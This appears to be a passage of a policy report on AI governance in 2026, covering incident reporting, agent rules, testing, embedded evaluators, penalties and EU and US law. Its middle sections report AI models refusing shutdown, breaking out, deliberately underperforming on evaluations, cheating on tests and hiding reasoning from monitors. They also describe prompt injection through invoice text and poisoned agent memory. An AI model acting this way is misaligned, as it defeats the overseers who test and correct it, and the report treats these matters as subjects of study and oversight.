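- In Seoul, the AI Basic Act sets no deadline for this single death. The company would cover it in its risk management, and other laws might require a report if the message counts as a network intrusion.
- In Shanghai, the operator would have hours, not days, if the disruption was serious enough for the cybersecurity rules. One misranked message might not be, even though somebody died.

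The shortest deadline therefore doesn't guarantee that an authority learns of the death. The European rule sets a longer reporting deadline than New York's or China's, but it covers the case most clearly because it applies when a person is harmed, regardless of how the model failed.

Near misses are a larger gap. If a dispatcher had noticed the misranked message in time, nobody would have died, but the flaw would remain at every other ambulance service. According to Schwab and colleagues, Gomez and colleagues found no duty to report near misses in either S.B. 53 or the EU AI Act. Aviation regulators collect such reports because near misses are much more common than crashes and often have the same causes.

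Public records give only a rough idea of the trend in AI incidents. Schwab and colleagues cite the AI Incident Database, which recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Some of the increase may come from wider use of AI and more press attention.

### Rules for AI agents

In version 3.0, TC260 divides agent risks into four groups. Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its invoices. An attacker could steal the agent's login or exploit permissions it never needed. The agent could misunderstand its task, or hidden text in an invoice could replace that task with another. A connected tool could return false data. Somebody could also plant a false entry in the agent's memory, such as new bank details for a supplier, and the agent might act on it weeks later.

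TC260 also warns that an agent with a legitimate task may start a cyberattack on its own because breaking into a system helps it complete the task. A filter designed to detect malicious users would miss this, since the user asked for nothing wrong.

Three governments have addressed agents separately. On 8 May 2026, China's Cyberspace Administration, planning commission and industry ministry published a set of opinions on agents, which Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates into English. Singapore's media authority, IMDA, had updated its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) to version 1.5 by May. In the United States, NIST started an agent standards initiative in February that supports industry standards, open protocols and research on security and identity.

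**Identity.** An agent needs its own identity so that others can distinguish its actions from its user's. If an invoice agent logs in as the finance manager, nobody can later tell which one approved a payment. The Chinese authorities want to explore public registration platforms that would list an agent's digital identity, abilities and developer. Under Singapore's framework, the company links the agent's identity to a person or department that is accountable for it. A public register would be more useful to outsiders, such as a bank that receives a request from an unfamiliar agent. NIST is examining how existing standards for identity and authorisation could work for agents.

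**Permissions.** Under the Chinese opinions, an agent must not go beyond what its user has authorised. Singapore advises companies to give an agent only the tools and data it needs for its task. Singapore's principle is safer where users are careless. If a manager gives an agent that pays invoices full access to the company's accounts, the agent can empty them without exceeding its authorisation. Allowing it to pay only known suppliers, and no more than €500 per payment, would contain the damage.

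**Approval points.** The Chinese authorities distinguish between decisions only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation and those the agent may make alone. They do not specify which decisions belong in each group, but say users keep the right to know what the agent decides and to overrule it. Singapore recommends human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions.

A simple calculation shows why approval points matter more for agents than for chatbots. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, errors are independent and a task has 20 steps, the chance of completing the task without an error is:

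0.99^20 ≈ 0.82

Almost one in five of the AI agent's 20-step payment tasks would contain a mistake. Asking a person to approve every step would catch more mistakes at first, but someone who sees hundreds of requests a day will soon approve them without reading them. It is probably better to ask for approval once, just before the money leaves the account, and to show the invoice beside the bank details.

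The Chinese authorities suggest exploring blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter afterwards, to make agents' behaviour traceable in important uses. Blockchain doesn't ensure that the record is complete. Singapore's framework relies on logging and continuous monitoring by the company. For the invoice agent, a useful record would include changes to its memory as well as its payments, because the false bank details may have entered its memory long before it made the payment.

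Governments and experts disagree about how far to trust such limits. Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts consider fears of runaway agents overstated, because people can still impose compute quotas, credit ceilings and access limits, and can shut systems down. This argument is good as long as the limits hold. The breakouts and refused shutdowns that TC260 cites mean that companies have to test the limits as well as the agent, though these cases don't prove that agents will escape control.

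The Chinese opinions do not appear to bind companies directly. In Geopolitechs' translation, the chapter on safety sets no penalties and mostly directs officials to study, explore or encourage something. The firmest passage covers sensitive sectors and key industries, where regulators are to decide which uses to permit and to apply filing, testing and product recalls in line with existing laws and standards. A company that makes a medical agent can therefore expect such duties, but they would come from existing laws or later rules. For agents used in office work and entertainment, the authorities prefer self-assessment and platform rules.

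The EU has no separate duties for agents, so an agent comes under the same rules as any other AI system with its purpose. An agent that ranks job applicants will be a high-risk system, while an agent that handles invoices probably won't be, even if it can spend all the money in the company's account. The July 2026 amendments include "Agentic AI" in a list of technologies for which outside assessors can seek approval, under emerging technologies that no other category covers.

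## Testing and evaluation before and after release

An evaluation is a test of a model or service that gives a result people can record and compare, such as the share of dangerous requests a chatbot refuses. Governments use evaluations to answer four questions.

| Question | Typical test | Who asks it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the service produce forbidden content? | Ask sensitive questions and count the bad answers | China |
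| Can the model do something dangerous? | Set it a hard task, such as breaking into a simulated network | EU, US and UK testers |
| Do its safeguards hold? | Try to get around its refusals and filters | EU, UK |
| Does the system perform as claimed? | Compare its results with the right answers, for the people and situations it will deal with | EU (high-risk systems), Singapore |

A chatbot could do well on two of these questions and badly on the others. It might summarise patients' notes accurately and never insult anyone, but also be able to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, and do so for anyone who claims to be writing a novel. Testers also set the model up differently for each question. They switch its safeguards off to find out what it can do, as AISI did with the Zero Energy network, and leave them on to find out whether users can get around them. Readers therefore learn little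 from news that a model has passed its safety tests unless they know which question the tests addressed.

### China's output tests

GB/T 45654-2025, the national standard that limits bad content in training data, also sets pass marks for a model's answers. SAMR expects companies to build three banks of test questions and update them at least monthly.

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
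|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on every type of risk | 2,000 | 1,000 for people to check, 1,000 for software | At least 90% of answers acceptable on each check |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

The largest bank covers 31 types of risk: the 29 that apply to training data, plus inaccurate answers and useless answers in sensitive services such as medical information and psychological counselling. Each type that concerns socialist core values or discrimination needs at least 50 questions, and every other type needs at least 20. Those minimums add up to 1,130 questions, so the company decides how to distribute the remaining 870.

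The 90% mark is stricter than it sounds. The questions concentrate on risky subjects, so a model that fails 10% of them would probably fail a much smaller share of ordinary chats. The mark also applies to the model's raw output, before any filtering by the service. But a user who gets a refusal can try again. If a model gives a bad answer to one risky question in ten, and each attempt is independent, a user who tries ten versions of a question will get at least one bad answer about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9^10).

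The bank of questions that the model must not refuse prevents companies from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything. The questions cover China's political system, history, culture and ethnic groups, as well as gender, age, occupation and health. A chatbot that avoided every question about Chinese history, for example, would do well on the refusal test but fail this one.

An average refusal rate can hide a complete failure on one type of risk. The refusal bank covers 17 types but needs only 20 questions on each, so one type may make up 4% of a bank of 500. A model could answer every question meant to stir up ethnic hatred, refuse all the others, and still pass the test about 95% of the time. A separate pass mark for each type would prevent this, though it would take more questions.

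Companies also write the questions themselves. SAMR suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again, but doesn't tell companies to keep the final assessment questions out of training. A model could therefore learn the answers before the assessment. Monthly updates reduce this problem, and provincial officials who try out a service can ask questions that the company has never seen.

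None of these tests measures what a model can do. A model capable of explaining how to make a nerve agent would pass if it reliably refused to do so.

After launch, the company has to monitor users' input for attacks, test the model regularly and repeat its safety assessment after each important update. Assessors look for a record of every repeat assessment. SAMR lets the company decide which updates are important, so assessors won't learn much from these records if the company defines "important" narrowly.

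Officials describe a broader testing scheme for version 3.0 of TC260's framework. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies told CNR that the scheme combines self-assessment by companies, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. Testing is supposed to continue throughout a system's life and change with the technology and the setting.

This division of work is sensible because the company knows its system best, an outsider has less reason to be generous, and the chance of a spot check gives both a reason to be careful. But the framework is voluntary, and in the same report Wang Zhiwei describes gaps in routine professional testing, including for safety guardrails.

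### Evaluation duties in the EU

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, or red-teaming. The Act leaves the details to the voluntary Code of Practice. In the twenty jurisdictions they studied, Schwab and colleagues found no other binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models.

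Signatories of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) carry out a full assessment before release and lighter tests at points they choose in advance, such as a certain amount of training compute or a new stage of development. The Code describes evaluations as "integral along the entire model lifecycle". According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the developer sends the AI Office a report before release covering the model's risks, safeguards and any outside evaluations, and must update it as the risks change.

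A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability or because the testers didn't bring that ability out. The Code therefore sets a standard for bringing it out, which is called elicitation. Testers should at least match the skill and effort of the people likely to misuse the model, and give it tools like those it will have in real use. If criminals would connect a model to hacking software and let it work for two days, the developer would learn very little from a test that gives it one attempt and no tools.

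Signatories may use a method below the state of the art only if it can conclusively rule out systemic risk. This wording keeps the Code from going out of date when better tests appear. It also gives the largest developers a lot of influence over the standard, since they invent many of the methods.

The Act lets developers do all their own testing, but the Code requires independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already known to be safe enough or the developer can't find qualified evaluators. CSIS reports a heated debate over this requirement. Developers objected that it went beyond the Act, while Bengio insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework".

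The exception for a failed search could cover many cases. Few organisations can test a frontier model well, and most of them will be busy if a developer starts looking three weeks before release.

Outside testing also continues after release. Kyrychenko and colleagues explain that signatories give several independent evaluators free access to the model and to its chain of thought, the reasoning text it produces before answering. This helps researchers who could not afford to run thousands of tests at commercial prices.

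### Government testers and outside review elsewhere

In the United States, the main federal tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. It evaluates models before release under voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements when Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in 2026, according to CSIS. Early access under the June 2026 executive order is also voluntary. Anthropic and other companies later signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

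American state lawmakers have repeatedly added mandatory outside evaluation to their bills and then removed it. New York's RAISE Act originally included this requirement, which met fierce opposition, and California's S.B. 53 added a similar one in July 2025. Neither final text includes it, and developers in both states only have to disclose whether they use outside evaluators.

S.B. 315, which Illinois approved in 2026, kept the requirement for outside evaluation and also placed obligations on the evaluators. Developers can show an evaluation done for Illinois to customers and officials elsewhere, so one state could change practice across the industry. That effect depends largely on whom Illinois accepts as an evaluator.

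Britain's AISI also depends on cooperation. Its research on frontier AI trends reports that it studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years, in fields including cyberattacks, chemistry and biology. AISI also tests safeguards by measuring how long its staff need to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. That time rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, though the testers still got past the safeguards of every system. When every safeguard can eventually be broken, measuring the effort required is more useful than a pass or fail result, because it helps developers judge whether a safeguard would stop an amateur or only delay a professional.

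AISI doesn't want to set binding rules. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it offers its expertise for an industry-wide effort on standards and names as a partner the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, presumably CAISI under a new name. Schwab and colleagues studied evaluation bodies and found that governments had given almost none of them the power to act on their findings. This may make companies more willing to share an unreleased model, because a bad result can't lead directly to a ban. The obvious drawback is that a developer can release the model despite a bad result.

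Singapore's government mainly supplies tools. Besides AI Verify, it offers Project Moonshot, an open-source toolkit released in 2024 with ready-made tests and red-teaming for language model products. AISI also publishes its testing software. These tools are most useful to smaller companies, which no government institute has time to test. However, a company that tests itself still chooses which tests to run and which results to show.

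### Independence

An evaluator's independence depends on who chooses them, what they are allowed to see, and whether they can publish their findings. An academic who tests a public chatbot chooses what to study and can publish freely, but sees only what any user can see. A consultant hired by the developer may have full access to the system but no right to publish.

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic began with METR. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire.

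| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| May see | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see | Agreed parts of training, evaluations and internal use |
| May publish | Its own findings; Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto | Its own findings and the limits on its work; OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

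METR had already reviewed Anthropic's own reports. In March 2026, for example, it reviewed an unredacted copy of a report on the risk that the model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work, which Anthropic supplied (METR, 2026). Someone reviewing only documents can find weak arguments but can't easily notice events that the company never recorded. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that METR's team now has company laptops, office space and internal tools, and that Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the team as they would to colleagues.

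Anthropic can make METR remove details such as customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models. METR may publicly say whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. This lets readers know when METR objects to a redaction that they can't judge for themselves.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners in large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had attacked that comparison a month before Anthropic published the terms. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at will, and that some METR employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies. METR discloses these ties, which are of a kind that might require an accountant to give up an audit.

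The ban on vetoes answers part of this criticism, but Anthropic still chose METR, whereas a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiner. The best defence of the choice is that there are few alternatives. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence and expertise, including knowledge of how tests go wrong, among the things evaluators need. A government inspector with no experience of frontier models would be more independent than METR but probably easier to mislead.

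OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the company's pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors and their planned work, but concludes that the pilot doesn't meet Altman's pledge.

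Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score without doing the job properly. Apollo, another assessor, is investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors.

By early December, Apollo was warning that limits on its access might keep it from reaching a definite answer, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo had secured in advance the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls an essential part of the agreement. Without that right, readers might have taken a lack of findings as evidence that there were no problems.

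Funding is another weak point. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that independent evaluation has no settled funding system, and that there is no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Accenture also helps businesses deploy AI, so it might hesitate to publish a harsh finding about a model its clients use.

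### Why a pass is weak evidence

A failed safety test is usually stronger evidence than a passed one. A model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can, but a model that doesn't might still succeed with other tools, more time or different instructions.

Testing may also come too late. Outside evaluators used to test mostly the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a developer's staff may have used the model internally long before then, with broad access to the company's systems. Much of the risk at that stage depends on company procedures that evaluators can't assess by testing the model alone, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use of the model.

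Some models also behave differently when they are being tested. In January 2026, the law firm CMS summarised AISI's findings in *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). Models could deliberately do badly on a test when told to, but there was no evidence yet that they did so spontaneously. The industry reports that TC260 later cited do describe spontaneous underperformance, in models that had noticed an evaluation. It is now common for models to notice evaluations. In one test before release, a recent model considered in almost every run whether it was being evaluated, according to Ifeng's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an account of AISI's latest research.

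Tests can also overstate a model's ability. AISI has found that models sometimes cheat on its tests, and it treats the number of cases it detects as a minimum. If a model copies the answer from the testers' own files, its score can make it look more skilled than it is and hide the fact that it cheated, which should itself worry the testers.

For a while, developers could deal with some of these problems by reading a model's chain of thought. Before cheating, a model may write out its plan there, and a second model can search for such plans automatically. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called this a new opportunity for safety but warned that it was fragile and that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed.

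AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and they have become better at leaving something out of that reasoning when told to. In simulated environments where models were told to escape, a monitor that could see only their actions missed recent models more often than earlier ones. The technical report behind these findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says that some of the changes came faster than the institute had expected.

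The trend seems to be partly a side effect of making models better. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that predict text more accurately after their initial training can also do more reasoning without writing it down. Later training can give them more control over what they write. OpenAI's researchers call their measures of both abilities imperfect, but expect models' written reasoning to become harder to monitor as the models become more intelligent.

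Losing written reasoning also affects work after release. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, based partly on 25 interviews with experts, divides oversight into auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Written reasoning can help with all three. Without it, an investigator trying to learn why an agent deleted a customer's files may have a complete log of the agent's actions but no explanation for them. The Code's rule that outside evaluators may read the chain of thought will also be less useful if the important reasoning happens outside it.

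None of this makes testing useless. The usual reply is that repeated and varied tests still reveal a great deal, and it is a good one. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each independent run, the chance of catching it at least once in *n* runs is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a model misbehaves once in 1,000 runs on average, 100 test runs have about a 10% chance of catching it, and 3,000 runs have about a 95% chance. This assumes that the model behaves in the test as it would in real use. Repeating the same test doesn't help if the model recognises it, so variety matters as much as the number of runs. Different testers can use different tools, copy the conditions of a real workplace, or run the same task with and without an announcement that a monitor is watching. If the results differ, the testers know that the model responds to observation, even without seeing its reasoning.

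AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. Models struggle to keep something out of tens of thousands of words of reasoning, and in the simulated environments, the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Bengio and colleagues recommend combining several imperfect safeguards so that one can stop what another misses. This works best when the safeguards fail for different reasons, since two monitors that read the same chain of thought may well miss the same plan.

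More testing is also risky, because agents can act against real people and systems during a test. After such an incident in its cyber tests, AISI paused the riskiest tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute resumed most evaluation work around the start of October, after restricting internet access, redesigning its tests and starting to monitor them as they run.

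## Legal force, supervision and penalties

A rule has formal force if it is law, and practical force if a company that ignores it loses something, such as money, customers or permission to operate. A rule can have one without the other. South Korea's AI Basic Act has been law since January 2026, but the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates has issued only guidance on AI, but a bank that ignores it risks losing its licence, according to Schwab and colleagues.

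### How voluntary texts gain practical force

China's standard GB/T 45654-2025, which limits bad training data and sets pass marks for answers, is formally a recommendation. But a company must file a safety assessment before opening a chatbot to the public, and officials expect the assessment to follow the standard. The company could argue that another method is just as safe, but it would have to persuade the same officials who decide whether it may launch. The standard is therefore close to compulsory for public services and optional for tools that a company uses only internally.

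European harmonised standards gain their force from a legal presumption, which arises in four steps:

1. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write a standard for certain requirements of the AI Act.
2. Experts from companies, national standards bodies and other groups draft it, and the national bodies vote on it.
3. The Commission checks the result and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.
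4. From then on, authorities presume that a provider that follows the standard meets the requirements it covers.

The presumption shifts the burden of proof. If an inspector doubts that the data behind a hiring system is "sufficiently representative", and the provider followed a harmonised standard on data, the inspector has to show why that wasn't enough. But a provider that used its own method has to show that the method was good enough. It may well succeed, but most companies will prefer to follow the standard so that they don't have to prove this.

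The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives no such presumption. In the final text of the July 2026 amendment to the AI Act, the Council of the European Union (2026) and the European Parliament describe codes of practice as having "limited legal effect". Developers may still rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance. Its practical force comes from supervision by the AI Office, which covers all developers of general-purpose models, including those that have not signed. The Commission has said it will mainly check whether signatories follow the Code, while other developers can expect more requests for information. It also takes commitments under the Code into account when setting fines. Meta refused to sign in 2025, so it has to explain its own methods, but it has the same duties under the Act as other developers.

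Procurement rules can also turn a voluntary standard into a condition of selling to the state, as Prabhakar and colleagues note. Japan did this in a 2026 guideline on generative AI. Suppliers fill in check sheets on testing, and agencies verify a system before release and again after a major model update. The guideline isn't law, and a company that sells nothing to the government can ignore it. But an expert told Schwab and colleagues that Japanese companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey".

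Financial supervisors are perhaps best placed to enforce AI guidance, because they already license the firms it addresses. Schwab and colleagues looked at five financial-sector documents on AI from India, Israel, South Korea, the UK and the UAE. None is a statute, but 15 of their 21 provisions came from a body that could enforce them. The UAE's guidance, for example, calls for qualified outsiders to review the cybersecurity of a bank's AI suppliers every year. A developer that has never dealt with the central bank may have to accept such a review to keep its bank customers.

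The weakness of this route is that it covers only problems that fall under the supervisor's existing rules, so a bank whose chatbot merely gives bad advice may have nothing to report.

### Supervisors and maximum penalties

The table compares the bodies that enforce the main binding rules. It includes Japan because the country's AI Promotion Act is a statute, though it relies on publicity and persuasion.

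| Place | Supervisor | Main powers | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | AI Office, within the Commission | Demand information, evaluate a model, order safeguards or withdrawal | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU, AI systems | National authorities; the AI Office for some systems | Inspect, order corrections, remove a system from the market | 7% or €35 million for banned practices; 3% or €15 million for most other breaches |
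| China | Cyberspace Administration, with other ministries and the police | Refuse a filing, order corrections, suspend a service | 10 million yuan under the Cybersecurity Law; more under privacy law |
| California | Attorney general | Sue for civil penalties | $1 million per violation |
| New York, from January 2027 | Attorney general; an office in the financial regulator receives reports | Sue for civil penalties | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
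| South Korea | Science ministry | Investigate and order corrections | 30 million won, about $20,000 |
| Japan | National government | Request information, give guidance, name companies publicly | None |

These maximums differ greatly for a large company. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in about $1.1 million an hour. California's maximum for one violation is slightly less than an hour of that revenue, and South Korea's is about a minute. A fine of 3% of annual revenue would be $300 million, or eleven days of revenue.

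A law with small fines can still deter violations. In California, a developer that publishes a false statement about its safety framework risks damage to its reputation and lawsuits from investors as well as a fine. But a company that weighed only the fine against the cost of delaying a profitable model would usually pay the fine.

South Korea's fines also cover only three violations: failing to tell users about generative or high-impact AI, failing to appoint a domestic representative where the law requires one, and disobeying an order from the ministry. A company that neglects its risk management can therefore be fined only if it disobeys an order. During the grace period, which runs until at least January 2027, the ministry plans to investigate only exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or serious violations of rights.

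The new AI article in China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, mostly gives tasks to the state: supporting research on algorithms, building up training data and computing power, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. Companies can hardly violate these provisions, and the higher penalties are in other articles. An operator that neglects its network security duties can face a fine of 2 million to 10 million yuan (up to roughly $1.4 million) if the consequences are especially serious, such as critical infrastructure losing its main function. The managers responsible can face personal fines of up to 1 million yuan.

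For a Chinese chatbot company, suspension is probably a greater threat than any of these fines, because regulators can stop the service while the company makes corrections, and it earns nothing from the service during that time. The EU can also remove a system from the market, but the AI Office has to tell the company its preliminary findings before deciding that the company has broken the rules.

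The July 2026 amendment to the AI Act expanded the AI Office's powers. The Office now supervises most AI systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI in very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise several sensitive categories, including AI used in critical infrastructure and justice, and systems provided by police forces and financial institutions.

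For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms during an inspection. It can also accept a company's promise to fix a problem and make that promise binding. If a company resists, the Office can impose a penalty for each day of delay, up to 5% of average daily turnover. For a company with €10 billion in annual turnover, the daily penalty would be:

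5% × (€10 billion / 365) ≈ €1.4 million

After about seven months, these penalties would exceed €300 million, the maximum ordinary fine for the same company. They are useful against a company that would rather pay a single fine than hand over its documents.

The AI Office needs enough qualified staff to use these powers. The amendment requires "adequate resources" for the Office but makes this subject to the EU's normal budget procedure, so the money isn't guaranteed. Inspectors will need to understand frontier models, and the companies they inspect can pay people with that knowledge much more.

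### The 2026 Digital Omnibus on AI

The Digital Omnibus on AI, officially Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, is the first substantive amendment to the AI Act. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council agreed on 29 June. The regulation came into force on 27 July, six days before most high-risk duties were due to start.

| Rules | Earlier starting date | Starting date now |
|---|---|---|
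| High-risk systems for listed purposes, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| National regulatory sandboxes | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Machine-readable marks, for generators already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Other transparency duties, such as disclosing deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
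| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| The first eight banned practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |

The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to treat the regulation as a general pause. That is good advice for developers of frontier models, which gained almost no extra time to comply, although companies that sell hiring software gained sixteen months.

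EU lawmakers blamed the delay largely on late standards. CEN and CENELEC missed the Commission's April 2025 deadline for delivering them. In the new regulation, lawmakers also acknowledged that member states were slow to set up the authorities and assessment arrangements the Act needs.

Providers could have complied with the Act even though the harmonised standards were late, because the standards are voluntary and the requirements are in the Act itself. But without the standards, each provider would have had to decide for itself what an "appropriate" level of accuracy was, and authorities in 27 countries might have disagreed with its answer. A large company can pay lawyers and engineers to prepare for that, but a small one might have spent its money on a method that the eventual standard made obsolete.

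The Commission first proposed to link the starting dates to the availability of standards, with a final deadline in case they never came. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, which makes planning easier. If the standards are late again, however, companies will have to comply without them or hope for another postponement. Under a recital, the Commission should have the supporting material ready "in due time", but recitals explain the law and create no duties of their own.

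*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they only give Brussels more time. The paper is largely right that the changes are cosmetic, since the requirements on risk management, data, documentation and human oversight are nearly the same as before. Raposo objects that the Act regulates too much and demands too much of high-risk systems. Someone who thinks the requirements are necessary would object to the delay because job applicants will wait sixteen more months for protection.

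The regulation does, however, change some substantive requirements. Lawmakers moved AI in machinery out of the Act's main regime, and the Commission has to write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028. The Commission can also limit duties under the Act where another product law already gives equal protection. Companies used to have to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, but now they only have to take measures to support it. These changes may spare manufacturers some duplicate work, but they don't clarify how accurate or representative a hiring system has to be.

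### The federal government against the states

The Trump administration wants one light national framework for AI in place of many state laws. Under the US Constitution a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, which is called pre-emption. A president can't repeal a state statute by order, so the administration has to work through Congress, the courts and federal funding. CSIS traces the main attempts up to June 2026:

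- In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a large budget bill, then dropped it.
- The AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended directing AI funding away from states with burdensome rules. It also recommended that the Federal Communications Commission examine whether state AI laws interfere with its work.
- A presidential order in December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined further limits on funding.
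- In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national framework that would override both existing and future state laws.

By June 2026 these efforts had not overturned California's S.B. 53 or New York's RAISE Act, but a state that expects to lose in court or lose federal money may enforce its law more cautiously.

Supporters of pre-emption argue that a company shouldn't have to follow fifty sets of rules. This is a serious concern for AI in general, because states have introduced hundreds of bills. The argument is weaker for frontier models, because California and New York now use the same compute and revenue tests and both rely on published safety frameworks. Their reporting deadlines differ, but a company can satisfy both by meeting the shorter one.

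A federal law's effect would depend on what replaced the state rules. If Congress copied California's approach, large developers would keep most of their present duties, but Illinois's requirement for outside evaluation could disappear. If Congress overrode the states without setting duties of its own, the United States would have no binding safety rules written specifically for frontier developers. CSIS recommends building on the state laws, which have already shown what duties legislators and companies will accept.

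Britain has also put off a general AI law. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office published Andy Burnham's call for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The government wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. According to Business Quarter, Burnham indicated that such principles should come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had requested in September.

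Starting with international principles makes some sense for Britain, where people mostly use models built elsewhere. But negotiations among the G20 could take years, and any resulting compact might not be binding. In the meantime, British regulators have only their existing powers.

### Twenty jurisdictions, provision by provision

Schwab and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on legal force. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, they searched for rules on general-purpose AI in nineteen countries and the EU. They excluded the United States and China to study places that must govern frontier models built by others.

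The researchers found 101 relevant documents, from statutes to strategies, and divided them into provisions, normally one per section. They recorded who had to do what, whether the document was binding, and the consequences of not complying. When they searched a jurisdiction's official sources and found no rule on a subject, they recorded the absence as a finding. Experts on each jurisdiction then reviewed the findings.

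Of the 382 provisions, 85 (22%) were in binding law. The EU had 26 of these and Brazil had 18, together more than half. The UK had 12 and South Korea had 8. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions had no binding provisions of their own, including France and Germany, where EU law applies directly.

| Area | In binding law | Common gap |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing systemic risk | 10 provisions, of which 2 reach a developer | Fewer than a quarter of all provisions send the result to a named authority |
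| Evaluating and verifying models | 6 of 136 provisions | Most name a kind of test but no pass mark |
| Prohibitions and monitoring | About half of the 90 bans on uses, and a fifth of the 24 bans on capabilities | 56% of the prohibitions don't say who would notice a breach |
| Reporting serious incidents | Only the EU binds the provider of an AI model or system | 19 of 27 provisions state no consequence for failing to report |

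The number of provisions a country has is a poor guide to their legal force. The UK has 44 provisions across sixteen documents, more than almost any other country, but only twelve are binding. All twelve are in two laws, one on online safety and one on crime and policing, and none places a duty on developers of general-purpose models. Japan has 25 provisions, none of them binding.

Strict wording didn't guarantee that a ban could be enforced either. Of 39 absolute bans, 27 included no way of detecting a breach. Conditional bans included one more often, mostly because they belong to regulatory systems that already have inspectors.

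The study finds that only the EU obliges model developers to evaluate their models, but elsewhere Schwab and colleagues count Article 30 of South Korea's AI Basic Act as a binding evaluation provision that applies to the company that built the model. The discrepancy probably arises because Article 30 only tells companies to make an effort to have high-impact AI certified, and public agencies to give priority to certified products. This encourages testing through procurement, but it is much weaker than the EU's duty to evaluate.

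The 22% figure is based on a count of provisions, not duties. A statute that puts five duties into one section may count once, while a guide that spreads the same five over five sections counts five times. The share of duties that are binding could therefore be higher or lower than 22%. Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that their counts show where the text is dense rather than how strong the obligations are.

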